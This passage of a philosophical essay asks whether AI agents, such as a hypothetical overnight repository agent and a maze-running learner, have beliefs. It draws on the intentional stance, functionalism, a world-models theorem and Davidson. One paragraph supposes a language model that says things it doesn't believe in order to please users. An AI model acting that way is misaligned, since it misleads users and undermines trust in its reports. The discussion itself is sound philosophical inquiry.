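The bottom two rows show the method's limits. The switching path counts as an agent's only because the researchers allowed for a change of goal. Otherwise, the device description would have scored much better. The random walk was classified as a device's, but a model that gave every move a probability of a quarter would have scored better than both descriptions. The calculation only compares descriptions that someone has thought of, so the better one may still be poor.

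Orseau and colleagues also deliberately leave out the design stance, which is often the strongest alternative for software. If a developer had written a script that merged every fix after half an hour, we could predict the merge perfectly from the script, and attributing beliefs to the agent would add nothing. However, the intentional stance can still be useful for a purely reactive system. One of the neural networks in AlphaGo, the program that mastered the board game Go, can play at a high level by responding directly to the board without searching ahead. A description of how it responds would be a huge list of numbers, but "it wants to win at Go" is short and predicts its behaviour well.

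### Changing what an action does

In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) criticise Orseau and colleagues' method for considering only what a system actually does. By that method, a rock that happens to be exactly the right size to block a pipe could be described as trying to stop the water. Kenton and colleagues add that a single choice between two options is too little behaviour for any description to compress. Their own criterion is that an agent would act differently if its actions affected the world differently. The rock fails this test because it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider.

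Their main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. The floor is icy, so the mouse goes the way it intends with probability 0.75 and otherwise slides the opposite way. If it sets off to the right, it gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, and if it sets off to the left, 0.3. Putting the cheese on the left with probability 0.9 instead reverses these numbers. So does leaving the cheese alone and making the floor so icy that the mouse slides the wrong way with probability 0.75. In both cases, a mouse that is after the cheese should start setting off to the left, while a mouse that goes right out of habit should not.

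Kenton and colleagues add that the mouse must be aware of the change, which looks circular if awareness is already a kind of belief. They avoid this by letting the mouse learn from repeated trials under the new conditions, so the experimenter has to check only that the mouse had the chance to learn about the change.

By this criterion a thermostat is not an agent, because it would keep signalling "heat" even if someone rewired the heater to cool the room. Its designers would have built it differently if the heater had worked that way, so the thermostat together with its design process does qualify. Kenton and colleagues say the same about most reinforcement-learning agents. Training would have produced a different policy in a different environment, but the policy is fixed once training ends. The trained maze runner would not meet the criterion if it kept pressing "left" after someone had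 swapped its controls.

This appears to conflict with the odds of 110,000 to 1 in the maze runner's favour, but the conflict disappears if the observer also scores trials with swapped controls. A model of a planner that can learn would predict new button presses on those trials, while the maze runner would keep making the old ones, so the odds would shift against the maze runner. Successful prediction under familiar conditions supports little more than a claim about those conditions.

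A language agent is better placed because it can adapt without changing its weights. The operator could set up a copy of the repository where merging automatically runs the tests and undoes the merge if they fail, and explain this in the instructions. It would then be sensible to skip running the tests beforehand. An agent that skips them there but runs them elsewhere is responding to the effects of its actions. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) bases its definition of "functional agency" on this criterion and keeps the definition separate from any claim about experience.

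Changes like these can also reveal what an agent takes to be the case. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024) describes a doctor whose patients have diseases that an observer can't see. By changing which diseases are present and watching how the doctor's treatments adapt, the observer can work out how common the diseases are and which of them causes the other. In simulations, this method gave exact results when the doctor always chose the best treatment, and it still recovered the causal structure with high accuracy when she sometimes chose the worse one. The observer must be able to change the world in many ways, but never has to question the doctor or look inside her head.

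### A machine that looks up its answers

A lookup table could in principle produce any behaviour. Ned Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, imagines a machine that stores every sensible conversation of a certain length. When someone types a sentence, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with it and prints the next line. It would talk like an intelligent person in every conversation anyone had or could have had with it. Block concludes that two systems can match in all their actual and possible behaviour and still differ in intelligence because they process information differently. The same argument applies to belief, and to an agent that acts, for which the table would list a command for every possible sequence of test results and error messages.

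*Behaviorism and psychologism* replies that the machine's linguistic behaviour is enough to show that it lacks intelligence, without appeal to its inner workings. That is hard to accept if the behaviour really is the same in every possible conversation. Orseau and colleagues' comparison doesn't exclude the machine either. It would classify the machine as an agent, because a goal is a far shorter description than an enormous table.

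Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's marionette condition better distinguishes Block's machine from the repository agent. Whoever filled in Block's table chose every line, as a puppeteer chooses every movement, but nobody chose the agent's commands one by one. Adding this condition means giving up pure interpretationism, and Block's machine is a good reason to do so. How a system produces its behaviour matters to whether it has beliefs, at least enough to rule out a table that someone else filled in.

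The lookup-table machine gives us much less reason to doubt judgements about real agents. If each command could have ten different results, a table covering fifty steps would need about 10⁵⁰ entries, roughly the number of atoms in the Earth. Dennett argues similarly about brains that a modest increase in what a system can do tends to multiply the complexity of a brute-force design, so anything compact and versatile must represent its world economically. Varied behaviour is therefore evidence about how a system works internally. Small tables are still a practical worry, because a model may have memorised the solution to a well-known bug. The operator can guard against this by testing the agent on code written last week.

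### The charge that the stance is too generous

Dennett applies the intentional stance to clams, to apple trees that are "cautious" about concluding that spring has come, and even to lightning, which an electrician told him always wants to find the best way to ground. Critics take this breadth as a reason to reject the theory.

Shevlin (2026), in *Three frameworks for AI mentality*, answers this charge as it applies to chess computers. A chess computer's "beliefs" are confined to the game, whereas a language model has belief-like states about almost everything people can put into words, can combine them, and in an agent uses them to guide real actions. Shevlin suggests treating belief as a matter of degree along several dimensions, such as how well a state responds to evidence and how widely the system can draw inferences from it. The thermostat then scores close to zero on each, and nobody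 has to find the exact point at which belief begins.

This reply belongs to the last of three frameworks Shevlin compares. On the "mindless machines" view, language models have no mental states and people should stop attributing any to them. Many of its supporters argue that a model only predicts the next word, but Shevlin answers, much as List does, that this doesn't rule out a psychological description. On the "mere roleplay" view, the attributions are false but useful, like talk about characters in a novel. On the "minimal cognitive agents" view, which Shevlin finds promising, models may really have beliefs and desires, but perhaps few other mental states. Models are better candidates for belief than for pain or nausea, since the everyday concept of belief depends less on the underlying mechanism.

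Counting only the attributions that do better than rival explanations largely answers the objection that the intentional stance attributes beliefs too generously. This restriction excludes lightning, which physics explains better. The thermostat is a borderline case, as Orseau and colleagues also judge it, because "heat when the room is below the set temperature" and "keep the room near the set temperature" are about equally short.

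### Whether useful means true

The other main objection is that a useful description can be false. In *Is Intentional Ascription Intrinsically Normative?*, Fodor and Lepore quote Dennett's summary of a view he saw emerging among philosophers, that strictly speaking there are no beliefs, although talk of them is "practically indispensable". Engineers use Newton's mechanics knowing that Einstein's is more accurate. Similarly, an operator can say "it believes" purely to predict what her agent will do, without thinking that there is any such state. Shevlin calls such attributions "ironic", and the roleplay view recommends them.

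Even if we attribute beliefs only ironically, we still have to explain why doing so successfully predicts behaviour. This is easy for characters in a novel, because an author with real beliefs worked out what they would do. Shevlin thinks that early language models, which drifted from one voice to another, might be explained as a patchwork of human text. He compares them to the Surrealists' game of adding to a picture while seeing only part of it. That explanation is less convincing for an agent that keeps to a goal, takes in new information and changes its plan accordingly.

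Dennett answers the charge by asking whether anyone could profit by betting on the patterns. Astrologers also claim to see patterns in human affairs, but people have got rich only by selling those patterns, not by betting on them. He adds that beliefs can be causes. A sign that reads "Free Lunch" draws a bigger crowd in New York than in Tokyo, and the size of the crowd depends on how many people come to believe that lunch is free, much more than on the colour of the lettering. An operator has similar evidence that an agent's beliefs affect its behaviour if changing what the agent has read about the tests changes whether it merges, but rewording the same information does not.

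List thinks that Dennett concedes too much by defining agency as explanatory success, because agency then seems to depend on the observer. For List, explanatory success is only evidence of agency, though especially strong evidence if no other explanation will do. To find out whether a system's goals and beliefs control its actions, he would test whether they explain those actions more accurately, informatively and economically than its low-level states do. List's account answers the objection about observers better than Dennett's definition does. Because evidence can mislead, List can say that Block's machine only looks like a believer, whereas it is one under Dennett's definition.

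List also considers the objection that language models have no stable beliefs because their answers change when people reword a question. Following Levinstein and Herrmann, he replies that accurate internal representations would help a model to predict text, so whether a given model has them is largely an empirical matter. The intentional stance allows a simpler reply. If an agent's answers and actions shift with the wording, attributing a belief to it predicts its behaviour badly, so the attribution fails by the stance's standard.

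### An agent that nobody talks to

To use the intentional stance, a predictor needs to know what the system has encountered, what it is for and what it does. None of the four steps involves a conversation. Donald Davidson, who also ties belief to interpretation, denied that a creature without language could have beliefs. Dennett does not require language, and by his standard a solitary agent can have beliefs if its behaviour has enough pattern.

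The agent's beliefs get their definite content from its contact with the world. A thermostat's state is hardly about heat, since the same device could regulate the water level in a tank or the speed of a train. Dennett imagines improving the thermostat step by step, so that it can see people shivering, work out that Winnipeg is cold in December, and buy its own fuel. With each addition, it could do fewer other jobs without internal changes, and it becomes more reasonable to say that its states are about the temperature of this room. The repository agent reads files, runs programs and gets error messages back, so it has many such connections even when no one is interacting with it.

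An observer can attribute beliefs less precisely to an agent that doesn't speak. Dennett doubts that anyone could attribute a desire for a two-egg mushroom omelette with lightly chilled white Burgundy to a creature that couldn't ask for it. He also thinks language makes beliefs look more precise than they are, because speakers have to choose exact words. An observer of the maze runner can defend "it takes the exit to be over there" but hardly anything more specific. The repository agent writes notes and commands all night, so she can attribute more specific beliefs to it, provided she checks its words against what it does later. In either case she needs to see many actions in varied conditions, so a single merge isn't enough.

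## Functionalism: what a state must do to count as a belief

Block's lookup-table machine suggests that whether a system has beliefs depends partly on how it produces its behaviour. Functionalists build their theory on this idea, holding that a state is a belief because of its typical causes and effects, whatever it is made of. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares mental states to hard drives, which can be made of plastic or steel and can use magnetic tape or lasers. Something is a hard drive because a computer can put it into a certain state and later get the right output from it.

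### The belief role

If the repository agent believed that the tests had passed, evidence such as a line in a test log should have been able to produce that state. The state should also have combined with the agent's other beliefs. If the agent believed that any program that passes its tests is ready to merge, it should have concluded that this program was ready. Finally, the state should have combined with the agent's desires to produce action, so an agent that wanted to deliver working code should have merged the program.

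Many functionalists add that a believer will usually assert what it believes when it has reason to be sincere. The philosopher Brian Loar gave less weight to assertion and inference than to perception and action. On his version, an agent that nobody questions overnight is about as good a candidate for belief as one that answers questions all day.

Desires need a role too, because beliefs produce action only in combination with them. *How AI Systems Can Be Blameworthy* describes the reward theory, on which a basic desire is a state of a system that learns from reward. For example, when Ella steps forward in a dance, Louis steps back and she smiles. Seeing her smile triggers a learning signal in Louis that makes him more likely to step back next time. The theory fits a reinforcement-learning agent well during training but less well afterwards, because the developers have fixed the agent's weights,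 so rewards no longer change them.

### Dispositions to act

Stalnaker and Marcus explain belief only in terms of how the believer is disposed to act. On Stalnaker's account, an agent believes something if it tends to act in ways that would satisfy its desires if this belief and its others were true. Merging the fix would satisfy a desire for working code if the tests had passed, so a disposition to merge is part of believing that they had. Marcus similarly describes a believer as disposed to act as if a certain situation were actual, given its needs, desires and circumstances.

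This account does not consider where the state came from. If a disk error had written "tests passed" in the agent's notes and the agent then acted on those words in every relevant way, the agent would believe that the tests had passed.

Stalnaker defines belief and desire together because the same belief leads to different actions when desires differ. Critics also point out that some beliefs hardly show in behavior. A Muscovite in 1937 who thought Stalin's purges were wrong might have carefully avoided acting on that opinion. A dispositionalist can reply that he would have spoken up if it had been safe. Similarly, an agent whose instructions forbid it to stop a merge could still believe that the tests had failed, if it would stop the merge once allowed.

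### Dispositions to think and feel

In *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots “Believe”*, Schwitzgebel treats a belief as a pattern of dispositions to think and feel as well as to act. Someone who believes that plaid dungarees are hideous tends to refuse to wear them, to think less of the taste of a friend who does, and to feel revulsion at the sight. He calls his view superficialism because it makes belief depend on this pattern and not on brain states or low-level architecture. He compares beliefs to personality traits. An extravert's brain explains her extraversion, but anyone with the same dispositions would be just as extraverted, whatever was in their head.

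His main defence is practical. Suppose Trina and Jordan both act, think and feel like people who find plaid dungarees hideous, but Jordan's internal architecture is so unusual that a strict theorist would say Jordan only "schmelieves" that the dungarees are hideous. People would soon want a word for what Trina and Jordan have in common, and they would use it far more often than "schmelieve" or the strict sense of "believe".

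Schwitzgebel treats a system that behaves like a believer but has no conscious experience as at best an in-between case, since it has only part of the pattern that makes up belief. He suggests saying that it has "belief*", which requires only the right behaviour and the right links between its internal states. His example is a nurse's robot that fetches pills from a drawer. If someone moves the pills while the robot is away, it will go to the old drawer, and people will naturally say that it thinks the pills are there. It also has to react sensibly to the empty drawer, by searching or calling for help. A robot that rolled back and held out an empty hand to the patient would be a much weaker candidate for belief*.

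A language model has belief* in a claim if it states the claim consistently, uses it when relevant, draws the obvious conclusions from it, rarely contradicts it, and gives it up only in response to evidence. When Schwitzgebel asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet in March 2025 which element is two places to the right of manganese in the periodic table, it answered iron, then counted along the table and concluded it was cobalt. He judged that the models of the time had stable enough dispositions for belief* that Paris is the capital of France, but not for belief* about the order of the elements. An investigator can look for the same inconsistency in newer models.

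### Representations and how the system uses them

Representationalists require something inside the believer that stands for what it believes. Jerry Fodor thought of it as a sentence in an internal language. Philosophers say that such a sentence is in a person's "belief box" when she uses it as a belief. The metaphor means that the system must be able to call up the sentence when it draws conclusions and when it works out how to get what it wants.

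The representation could also resemble a map. Moving a mountain on a map changes its distance from every town at once. Changing one sentence in a list leaves the others as they were, and someone has to work out which of them are now false. A language agent's notes are like the list. If the agent changes "tests passed" to "tests failed", an earlier line such as "ready for release" stays in the file until the agent removes it. An agent that stores its beliefs as sentences is therefore likely to contradict itself sometimes, and one contradiction doesn't show that it has no beliefs.

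### A history of learning

Fred Dretske held that a state represents something only if its function is to indicate that thing, and that the function comes from the system's history. Some marine bacteria contain tiny magnets that line up with the Earth's magnetic field and steer them away from oxygen-rich surface water, which is toxic to them. Evolution gave the magnets this function. Dretske still denied that the bacteria have beliefs, because they don't learn and have too few other internal states for the magnets to interact with.

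Butlin explains Dretske's conditions for belief with the example of a bird that learns to eat red pellets. The bird's visual system enters a certain state when red pellets are in front of the bird. The bird learns to peck when it is in that state. It learns this partly because the state correlates with red pellets. For Dretske, the state then counts as a belief that red pellets are there. A thermostat fails the conditions because its makers built in the connection between cold and heating.

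Dennett objected that it is unclear why learning could create this connection when evolution or a designer can't. Butlin thinks the conditions are also too easy to meet. AlexNet, a neural network that labels photographs, learned to give the label "panda" because some of its internal states correlate with pictures of pandas, but it pursues no goal. So he adds the condition that the learning must respond to how far an output helps to reach a goal. Reinforcement learning meets this condition, but AlexNet's training does not.

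Requiring a history also fits badly with functionalism. Two states could have the same causes and effects today even though only one has the right past. Some functionalists conclude that distant history is irrelevant. Others define a belief's typical causes broadly enough to include those that shaped the system as it learned.

### Four systems compared

A reinforcement-learning agent without a model of its world learns how good each action is in each situation, but not where the action leads. A common method is Q-learning, where Q(s, a) is the agent's estimate of the total reward that will follow if it takes action a in situation s. After each action, the agent moves this estimate some way in the direction of the error

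R + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a),

where R is the reward it has just received, γ is a discount on later rewards, and Q(s′, a′) is its estimate for the best action in the new situation.

Suppose the maze runner has to go forward at a junction and then turn left to reach the exit, which is worth 10 points. All its estimates start at 0, γ is 0.9, and each correction covers half the error. When the runner first turns left and reaches the exit, the error is 10, so its estimate for turning left rises to 5. The next time it goes forward at the junction, it gets no reward, but the error is 0.9 × 5 = 4.5, so its estimate for going forward rises to 2.25. The runner has learned to go forward without storing anything about where the exit is. If someone moves the exit, the runner has to learn the new values by trial and error. DQN, a program that learned to play Atari games in this way, lost its ability to play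 one game when its developers trained it on another.

An agent with a model stores where each action leads. *Information generation as a functional basis of consciousness* explains that an agent with a bird's-eye model of a maze can find the best path by simulating it internally, and can adapt to a new goal without trial and error. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) requires only that a model capture the properties that matter for its purpose, so a model of the maze could leave out the colour of the walls.

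Butlin (2023), in *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, argues that both kinds of system have a minimal form of agency, but that those which search forward through a model can reasonably be said to act for reasons. This is plausible, since the planner turns left because it represents that turning left leads to the exit, while the agent without a model turns left because that action has a high score.

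The table applies each version of functionalism to the four systems.

| What belief requires | Thermostat | Agent without a model | Agent that plans with a model | Language agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dispositions to act (Stalnaker, Marcus) | Barely met, since it has a single response | Met within its one task | Met across many goals | Met if its behaviour is stable |
| Dispositions to act, think and feel (Schwitzgebel) | Not met | A faint in-between case at most | An in-between case, unless it is conscious | An in-between case, unless it is conscious; a good candidate for belief* |
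| Representations with the right use (Fodor) | Not met, since its state does only one thing | Doubtful, since it stores how good actions are and not how things are | Met if it uses the model for different goals | Met if the program uses the notes in reasoning and planning |
| A history of learning (Dretske) | Not met, since its makers built in the response | Met in a minimal way | Met if it learned the model | Partly met, since the model learned to use text but a programmer designed the memory store |

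The theories disagree most about the agent without a model. Stalnaker and Dretske attribute something like beliefs about its maze to it, while a representationalist can say that it has only well-trained habits. The theories agree more about the language agent, but each one that counts it as having beliefs does so on a condition that a particular agent might not meet.

### A theorem about world models

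An agent might acquire a world model in training even if its designers didn't give it one. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that an agent must acquire one if it is good enough at a wide enough range of goals.

They assume a world with a finite number of states, at least two actions and fixed probabilities, in which every state can lead to every other. The agent sees the whole state of the world and doesn't choose at random. Its goals can be sequences of subgoals, such as reaching the door and then the exit, or a choice between several such sequences. A goal's depth is the number of subgoals in its longest sequence. For every goal up to depth n, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

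Under these assumptions, anyone who can set the agent goals and watch its choices can estimate the probability P that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state. The estimate P̂ satisfies

|P̂ − P| ≤ √[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))].

If P is 0.5 and the agent does at least 90% as well as possible, the error is at most about 0.075 for goals of depth 101 and about 0.0075 for goals of depth 10,001. Even an agent that often fails must contain an accurate model if its goals are deep enough, though that model may contain little information about rare events.

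The proof relies on either-or goals. Suppose a stiff door in the maze opens on 35% of pushes. The investigator tells the runner that it can succeed either by pressing the left button and then having the door open on at most k of the next 20 pushes, or by pressing the right button and then having the door open on more than k. The runner can't control the door, so it does best by first pressing the button for the more likely outcome. If k is 6, the door will open more than six times with probability 58%, so a perfect runner presses right. If k is 7, the door will open at most seven times with probability 60%, so it presses left. The investigator can infer from this switch that the door opens on about 7 pushes in 20.

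Richens and colleagues also tested the method in a randomly generated world with 20 states and five actions. Their agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumptions, but the method still recovered the probabilities with low average error. None of the tasks involved another agent. The researchers suggest that abilities such as planning and imagination could therefore arise from pursuing goals alone, without the complex social life to which some theories of animal intelligence attribute them.

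The result does not extend to short-sighted agents, whose goals concern only the next state. Such an agent can choose perfectly without its choices revealing any of the probabilities. If it presses the left button to open a door, that button may be the best one because it works nine times in ten, or because it works one time in ten and the other buttons never work.

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that choose at random and see only part of the world, provided δ is below one half. It also shows that much simpler goals are enough, each a choice between only two sequences. When part of the world is hidden, though, an agent can reach a goal without registering that it has done so. If its goals are only about what it observes, the agent need not know the hidden world at all.

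### From containing a model to believing

Richens and colleagues don't conclude that every capable agent has beliefs. They have proved that an agent's choices determine a model, but not that the agent uses one to plan, and they make no claim about what it knows. The theorem holds for any architecture, so it would apply to a lookup table like Block's if the table listed the right action for every goal. An investigator could work out the door's probability from the table, but nothing in the table would have to represent it.

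The model also covers how the world works, not what has happened in it. It might include how likely a fix is to break the program, but the operator claims that the agent believed these tests had passed last night. In the theorem's setting, an agent sees the whole state of the world, so it can't be wrong about whether the tests passed.

The method also does not test for mistaken models, because it recovers the true probabilities by assuming that the agent succeeds. Richens and colleagues describe a variant that would recover the agent's own model, accurate or not, by assuming that the agent acts almost as well as possible according to that model. But this already assumes that the agent has a model and acts on it. The theorem is better used to show that an agent is not just following a few habits if it succeeds at many unfamiliar goals with many steps. This removes one reason for denying that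 the agent has beliefs.

### What language models represent, and how they act

Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) argue in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* that language models meet the main conditions philosophers have set for representing the world. The models' internal states carry information about the world, affect the models' output, and take part in something like ordinary reasoning, as experiments on a model trained to play the board game Othello suggest. Training also selects internal states that help with prediction, much as evolution selects useful traits.

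The remaining condition is that the representations should have the same structure as what they represent. Patel and Pavlick gave GPT-3, an early language model, grids of zeros with a single 1 and a few examples that named the direction of the 1. When the examples used only north and east, it could also name south and west correctly, and it adapted when the researchers rotated the grids. GPT-3 seems to have learned how the directions relate to one another, and it needed only a few examples to connect them to a grid.

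But belief also requires dispositions to act, and Goldstein and Levinstein find the evidence for these indecisive. Programming agents provide some evidence, since they break a job into parts, write a plan, run tests and try something else when the plan fails. However, users set the agents' goals, many agents start each session with no memory of earlier ones, and training, the developer's instructions and the user's instructions can conflict. Goldstein and Levinstein consider the most serious threat to be that an agent's behaviour can change when a prompt is reworded, a problem List also discusses. This instability makes it hard to say that the system is pursuing one goal by suitable means.

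Some of these doubts are weaker for the repository agent. It keeps notes, so it doesn't start each night from nothing. Its goal came from the operator, but employees get goals from their managers and still come to want to finish the job. The question is whether the goal then controls which steps the agent takes.

Goldstein and Levinstein offer two replies to the worry about instability. The first is to treat each session as a separate agent with its own beliefs and desires, which works if the operator's claim is only about last night. The second is that the model has a constant goal, such as pleasing the user, and sometimes says things it doesn't believe. The second reply could explain away almost any inconsistency, so an investigator should accept it only if she can predict which answers the model will give to please which users.

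### Objections and replies

Critics say the belief role is too easy to fill. Goldstein and Levinstein admit that even a Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner, may meet some of their conditions to some extent. They reply, much as Shevlin does, that language models meet these conditions to a much higher degree. A functionalist can also require that a state fill the whole role to count as a belief. A thermostat's state doesn't, because it never combines with other states. By the same standard, a line in an agent's notes that triggers a merge and affects nothing else is not a belief.

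Another objection is that the machine's symbols mean nothing to it. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller imagine an octopus that listens in on two islanders' messages through an undersea cable and learns to imitate them without having seen anything on land. When one islander describes a catapult she has invented, they argue, the octopus can't know what she means. Goldstein and Levinstein take no position on the octopus, but deny that representation requires direct contact. A barometer represents a coming storm even though the storm doesn't cause its reading; falling air pressure causes both. Text about cats likewise connects a model to cats, since cats led people to write it. The repository agent's connection to its subject matter is more direct, since it can run the tests itself.

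Goldstein and Levinstein answer the related complaint that models merely repeat memorised text by pointing to a small model that Nanda and colleagues trained to do a form of arithmetic. The model first memorised the training examples, getting all of them right but doing badly on new ones. With more training, it learned a general method and stopped relying on the memorised answers. This case shows that training to predict can produce more than memorisation, though it doesn't show that a model has understood any particular thing.

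Whether belief needs consciousness is harder to settle. Schwitzgebel thinks that people ascribe beliefs partly because they care what others privately feel and think. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini reply that if an advanced alien species contacted us, we could know that they had beliefs and desires while remaining unsure whether they were conscious. Their example is persuasive when the aim is to predict and explain action, as the operator's is. If she wants to stay neutral on whether belief needs consciousness, she can claim that the agent has belief* and make the same predictions.

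A machine's concepts may also differ from ours. When the agent writes "tests passed", it may only be tracking whether a command ended without an error, which can happen when no tests ran at all. There is some evidence that models' concepts resemble people's. Musker and Pavlick asked GPT-4 whether various objects counted as, for example, a mop. Like people's answers, its answers depended more on what the object was like and how someone used it than on why someone had made it. This doesn't show that "passed" means the same to the agent as to the operator. She can check with a run in which the command succeeds but no tests run. If the agent still writes "tests passed", she should attribute to it only the belief that the command ended without an error.

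Goldstein and Levinstein also raise the possibility that language models are so unlike familiar minds that there is no definite answer to whether they have beliefs. In that case, people may have to decide how to apply the word "belief" to them, but would still need to know which parts of the belief role a given system fills.

### Where functionalism and interpretationism disagree

Functionalism can be compatible with interpretationism. Dennett describes beliefs partly by their role, and Schwitzgebel's superficialism, like Dennett's theory, ignores low-level architecture. Interpretationists disagree mainly with functionalists who require particular representations or a particular history for belief.

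Schwitzgebel asks us to imagine something made entirely of balsa wood that behaves in every situation like a person who believes that plaid dungarees are hideous. Such a thing is presumably physically impossible, but a pure interpretationist has to say that it would have the belief. A representationalist would deny this, because solid wood contains nothing that could represent dungarees. Conversely, a model might contain detailed representations of a program but act in too disorganised a way for anyone to predict its actions by attributing beliefs and desires to it. An interpretationist would then deny that it had beliefs. A representationalist might still find that some of the representations worked as beliefs, depending on what they did inside the model.

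Theories of belief can disagree about two physically identical systems if the systems have different histories. Suppose a random process happened to produce the same weights as months of training. An interpretationist would attribute the same beliefs to both models, because they would act alike. A follower of Dretske would say that the randomly produced model had no beliefs until it had learned something itself.

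The important case for the operator is one where two agents both merged a fix, but for different reasons. One relied on a line in its notes that said "tests passed", while the other merges after every fix. A representationalist can tell them apart by finding out how the note affected each agent's internal processing. An interpretationist can tell them apart only if they would behave differently in some other situation, such as one where the note says "tests failed".

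## Whether a believer needs other people

Interpretationists and functionalists can both attribute beliefs to a creature that has spent its whole life alone. Donald Davidson, though an interpretationist, thought such a creature could not have beliefs. He argued in *Thought and Talk* (1975) and *Rational Animals* (1982) that only creatures with a language can think. If he was right, the maze runner has no beliefs, however well it runs mazes, and the operator has to ask whether her repository agent has a language or only produces text in one.

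### One belief needs many others

Davidson takes an example from the philosopher Norman Malcolm. A dog chases a cat towards an oak. At the last moment the cat swerves and runs up a maple, and the dog, which missed this, barks up the oak. Malcolm thinks that anyone watching could rightly say the dog believes the cat went up that oak tree. The oak is also the oldest tree in sight, so Davidson asks whether the dog believes that the cat went up the oldest tree in sight. A person could believe one and not the other. With the dog, he can't make sense of the question. His argument runs as follows:

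1. A belief has its content only because of its place among many other beliefs. To believe that something is a tree, one must believe a good deal about trees, such as that they grow, need water and can burn, though no single item is compulsory.
2. A creature has that many beliefs only if its behaviour forms a very complex pattern.
3. Only creatures with a language behave in such a pattern.

Most of the background beliefs must also be true. In *Thought and Talk*, which Starzak and Newen quote in *How to ascribe beliefs to animals*, Davidson writes that "too much mistake simply blurs the focus". On this view, someone who is wrong about nearly everything to do with squirrels has no beliefs about squirrels.

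The most doubtful part of this argument is its claim about how many other beliefs a belief needs. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Animal Minds* reports the objection that no two people share all their background beliefs about cats, so a strict version of the first premise would imply that no two people can have beliefs about the same cat. If partial overlap is enough, a dog that expects cats to run, climb and scratch may have enough too. The third premise also lacks support. Roskies points out in *Davidson on Believers* that even if beliefs and sentences both have finely distinguished contents, it doesn't follow that sentences are the only things that do. If Jerry Fodor is right about an inner language of thought, animals could have such contents without speech. Davidson himself concluded only that there "probably can't be much thought without language".

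This argument gives more reason to attribute beliefs to the repository agent than to the dog. The agent can say that a failed test may indicate a broken program, that a log can be out of date, and that a skipped test proves nothing. An investigator still has to find out whether it uses these statements together. The maze runner has almost no web of related beliefs.

### Beliefs that nobody can put into words

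Stephen Stich agrees that background beliefs determine a belief's content, but he draws a milder conclusion. According to Starzak and Newen, he allows that a creature could have beliefs while having far fewer of them than people do. But people have to report those beliefs in their own words, which carry human background beliefs. If the creature shares too few of these, it may believe something that no human sentence expresses. Animals could then have beliefs even if no one could ever be justified in saying which ones.

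The reporter may not need so much common ground. Several philosophers cited in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reply that researchers can study which differences an animal responds to and then stipulate a meaning for their words that attributes no more than that. An observer of the maze runner could stipulate that "exit" means only the square where the runner has received its reward. Starzak and Newen add that sufficiently flexible behaviour can show that an animal has beliefs before anyone can say what those beliefs are.

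Stich's point is still a useful warning, especially for language agents. The repository agent writes "tests passed" in perfect English, so it is easy to assume that it shares our background when it may not. We are less likely to assume that the maze runner shares our idea of an exit.

### Surprise and the idea of being wrong

Davidson's main argument would rule out a solitary believer even if it had plenty of beliefs. Ludwig (2011), in *Triangulation Triangulated*, sets out its three premises:

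1. Every thought, including hopes, fears and intentions, requires beliefs.
2. Having a belief requires having the concept of belief.
3. Having the concept of belief requires having a language.

Davidson supports the second premise with an example. A man believes there is a coin in his pocket, empties the pocket and finds none. To be surprised, and not merely startled, he has to notice the contrast between his earlier belief and his present one. He therefore comes to believe that his earlier belief was false, which is a belief about a belief. Davidson holds that nobody could have a general stock of beliefs without being open to such surprises.

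The third premise depends on the idea of error. To understand that a belief can be false is to understand that things are a certain way whatever anyone thinks. People who talk to each other understand this, because they can disagree only about a world they think they share. Davidson also needed to show that nothing except communication could provide this understanding, and he wrote, "I confess I do not know how to show this." Instead, he offered an analogy. If he were bolted to the ground, he could tell the direction of an object but not its distance. If he could move, he could sight the object from two places and triangulate to find the distance. He suggested that the idea of how things really are comes from a similar triangle, formed by two speakers and the object they are both responding to.

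Peter Carruthers rejects the second premise. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes his account, a mechanism in the head compares "there is a coin in my pocket" with "there is no coin in my pocket". When the two conflict, the mechanism widens the eyes, raises alertness and directs attention to the pocket. Being surprised is being aware of these changes, so the man can be surprised, and can change his mind, without thinking about his own beliefs.

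Evidence about infants casts doubt on both premises. Roskies argues that "the concept of belief" can mean several things, and that the argument fails whichever is meant. If it means understanding that someone else can be wrong about the world, most developmental psychologists think children lack it until about four, yet two-year-olds already say where they think the ball is. If it means only understanding that things may not be as one thinks they are, five-month-olds seem to have it. When Karen Wynn put two toys behind a screen, one after the other, infants looked longer if the screen came down to reveal only one. Monkeys react similarly in such experiments.

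A defender of Davidson can say that the infants are only startled. Longer looking doesn't prove that an infant has thought "I was wrong", and Carruthers's mechanism would explain the looking just as well. But the defender then has to explain why believing requires the kind of surprise that includes this thought. The coin example shows only that adults are capable of it.

Ludwig disputes the third premise with a case that involves only one person. She sees what looks like a man standing on a hillside. Two minutes later, from closer up, she sees a small withered tree in the same spot. Men don't turn into trees, so she has to give up one of her beliefs, and even alone she has a use for the idea of a false belief. Davidson's own analogy supports this reply, since a surveyor can triangulate alone by walking from one place to the other.

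The repository agent can do something similar through its notes. Suppose it writes "tests passed" and later finds a failed test in the log. If it marks the old line as a mistake and rechecks the steps that relied on it, it distinguishes what it took to be true from what is true. If it only overwrites the line, Carruthers's simpler account fits better. The maze runner without a model does neither, since it stores only how good its actions are.

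### What a solitary thought would be about

Davidson later used triangulation to answer a different question, that of what makes a given thought a thought about a cow. Cows usually cause such thoughts, but so do other things on the same causal path, such as the light that reaches the eye or whatever produced the cows. He argued that if we consider one creature alone, nothing singles out the cow as what the thought is about. When two creatures respond in similar ways to the cow, and also to each other, the causal paths cross at the cow. Davidson added that this fixes what they are thinking about only if they communicate with each other. Verheggen (2018), in *Davidson's Semantic Externalism*, defends the view that thought is essentially public in this way and argues that Davidson's early work already contained it.

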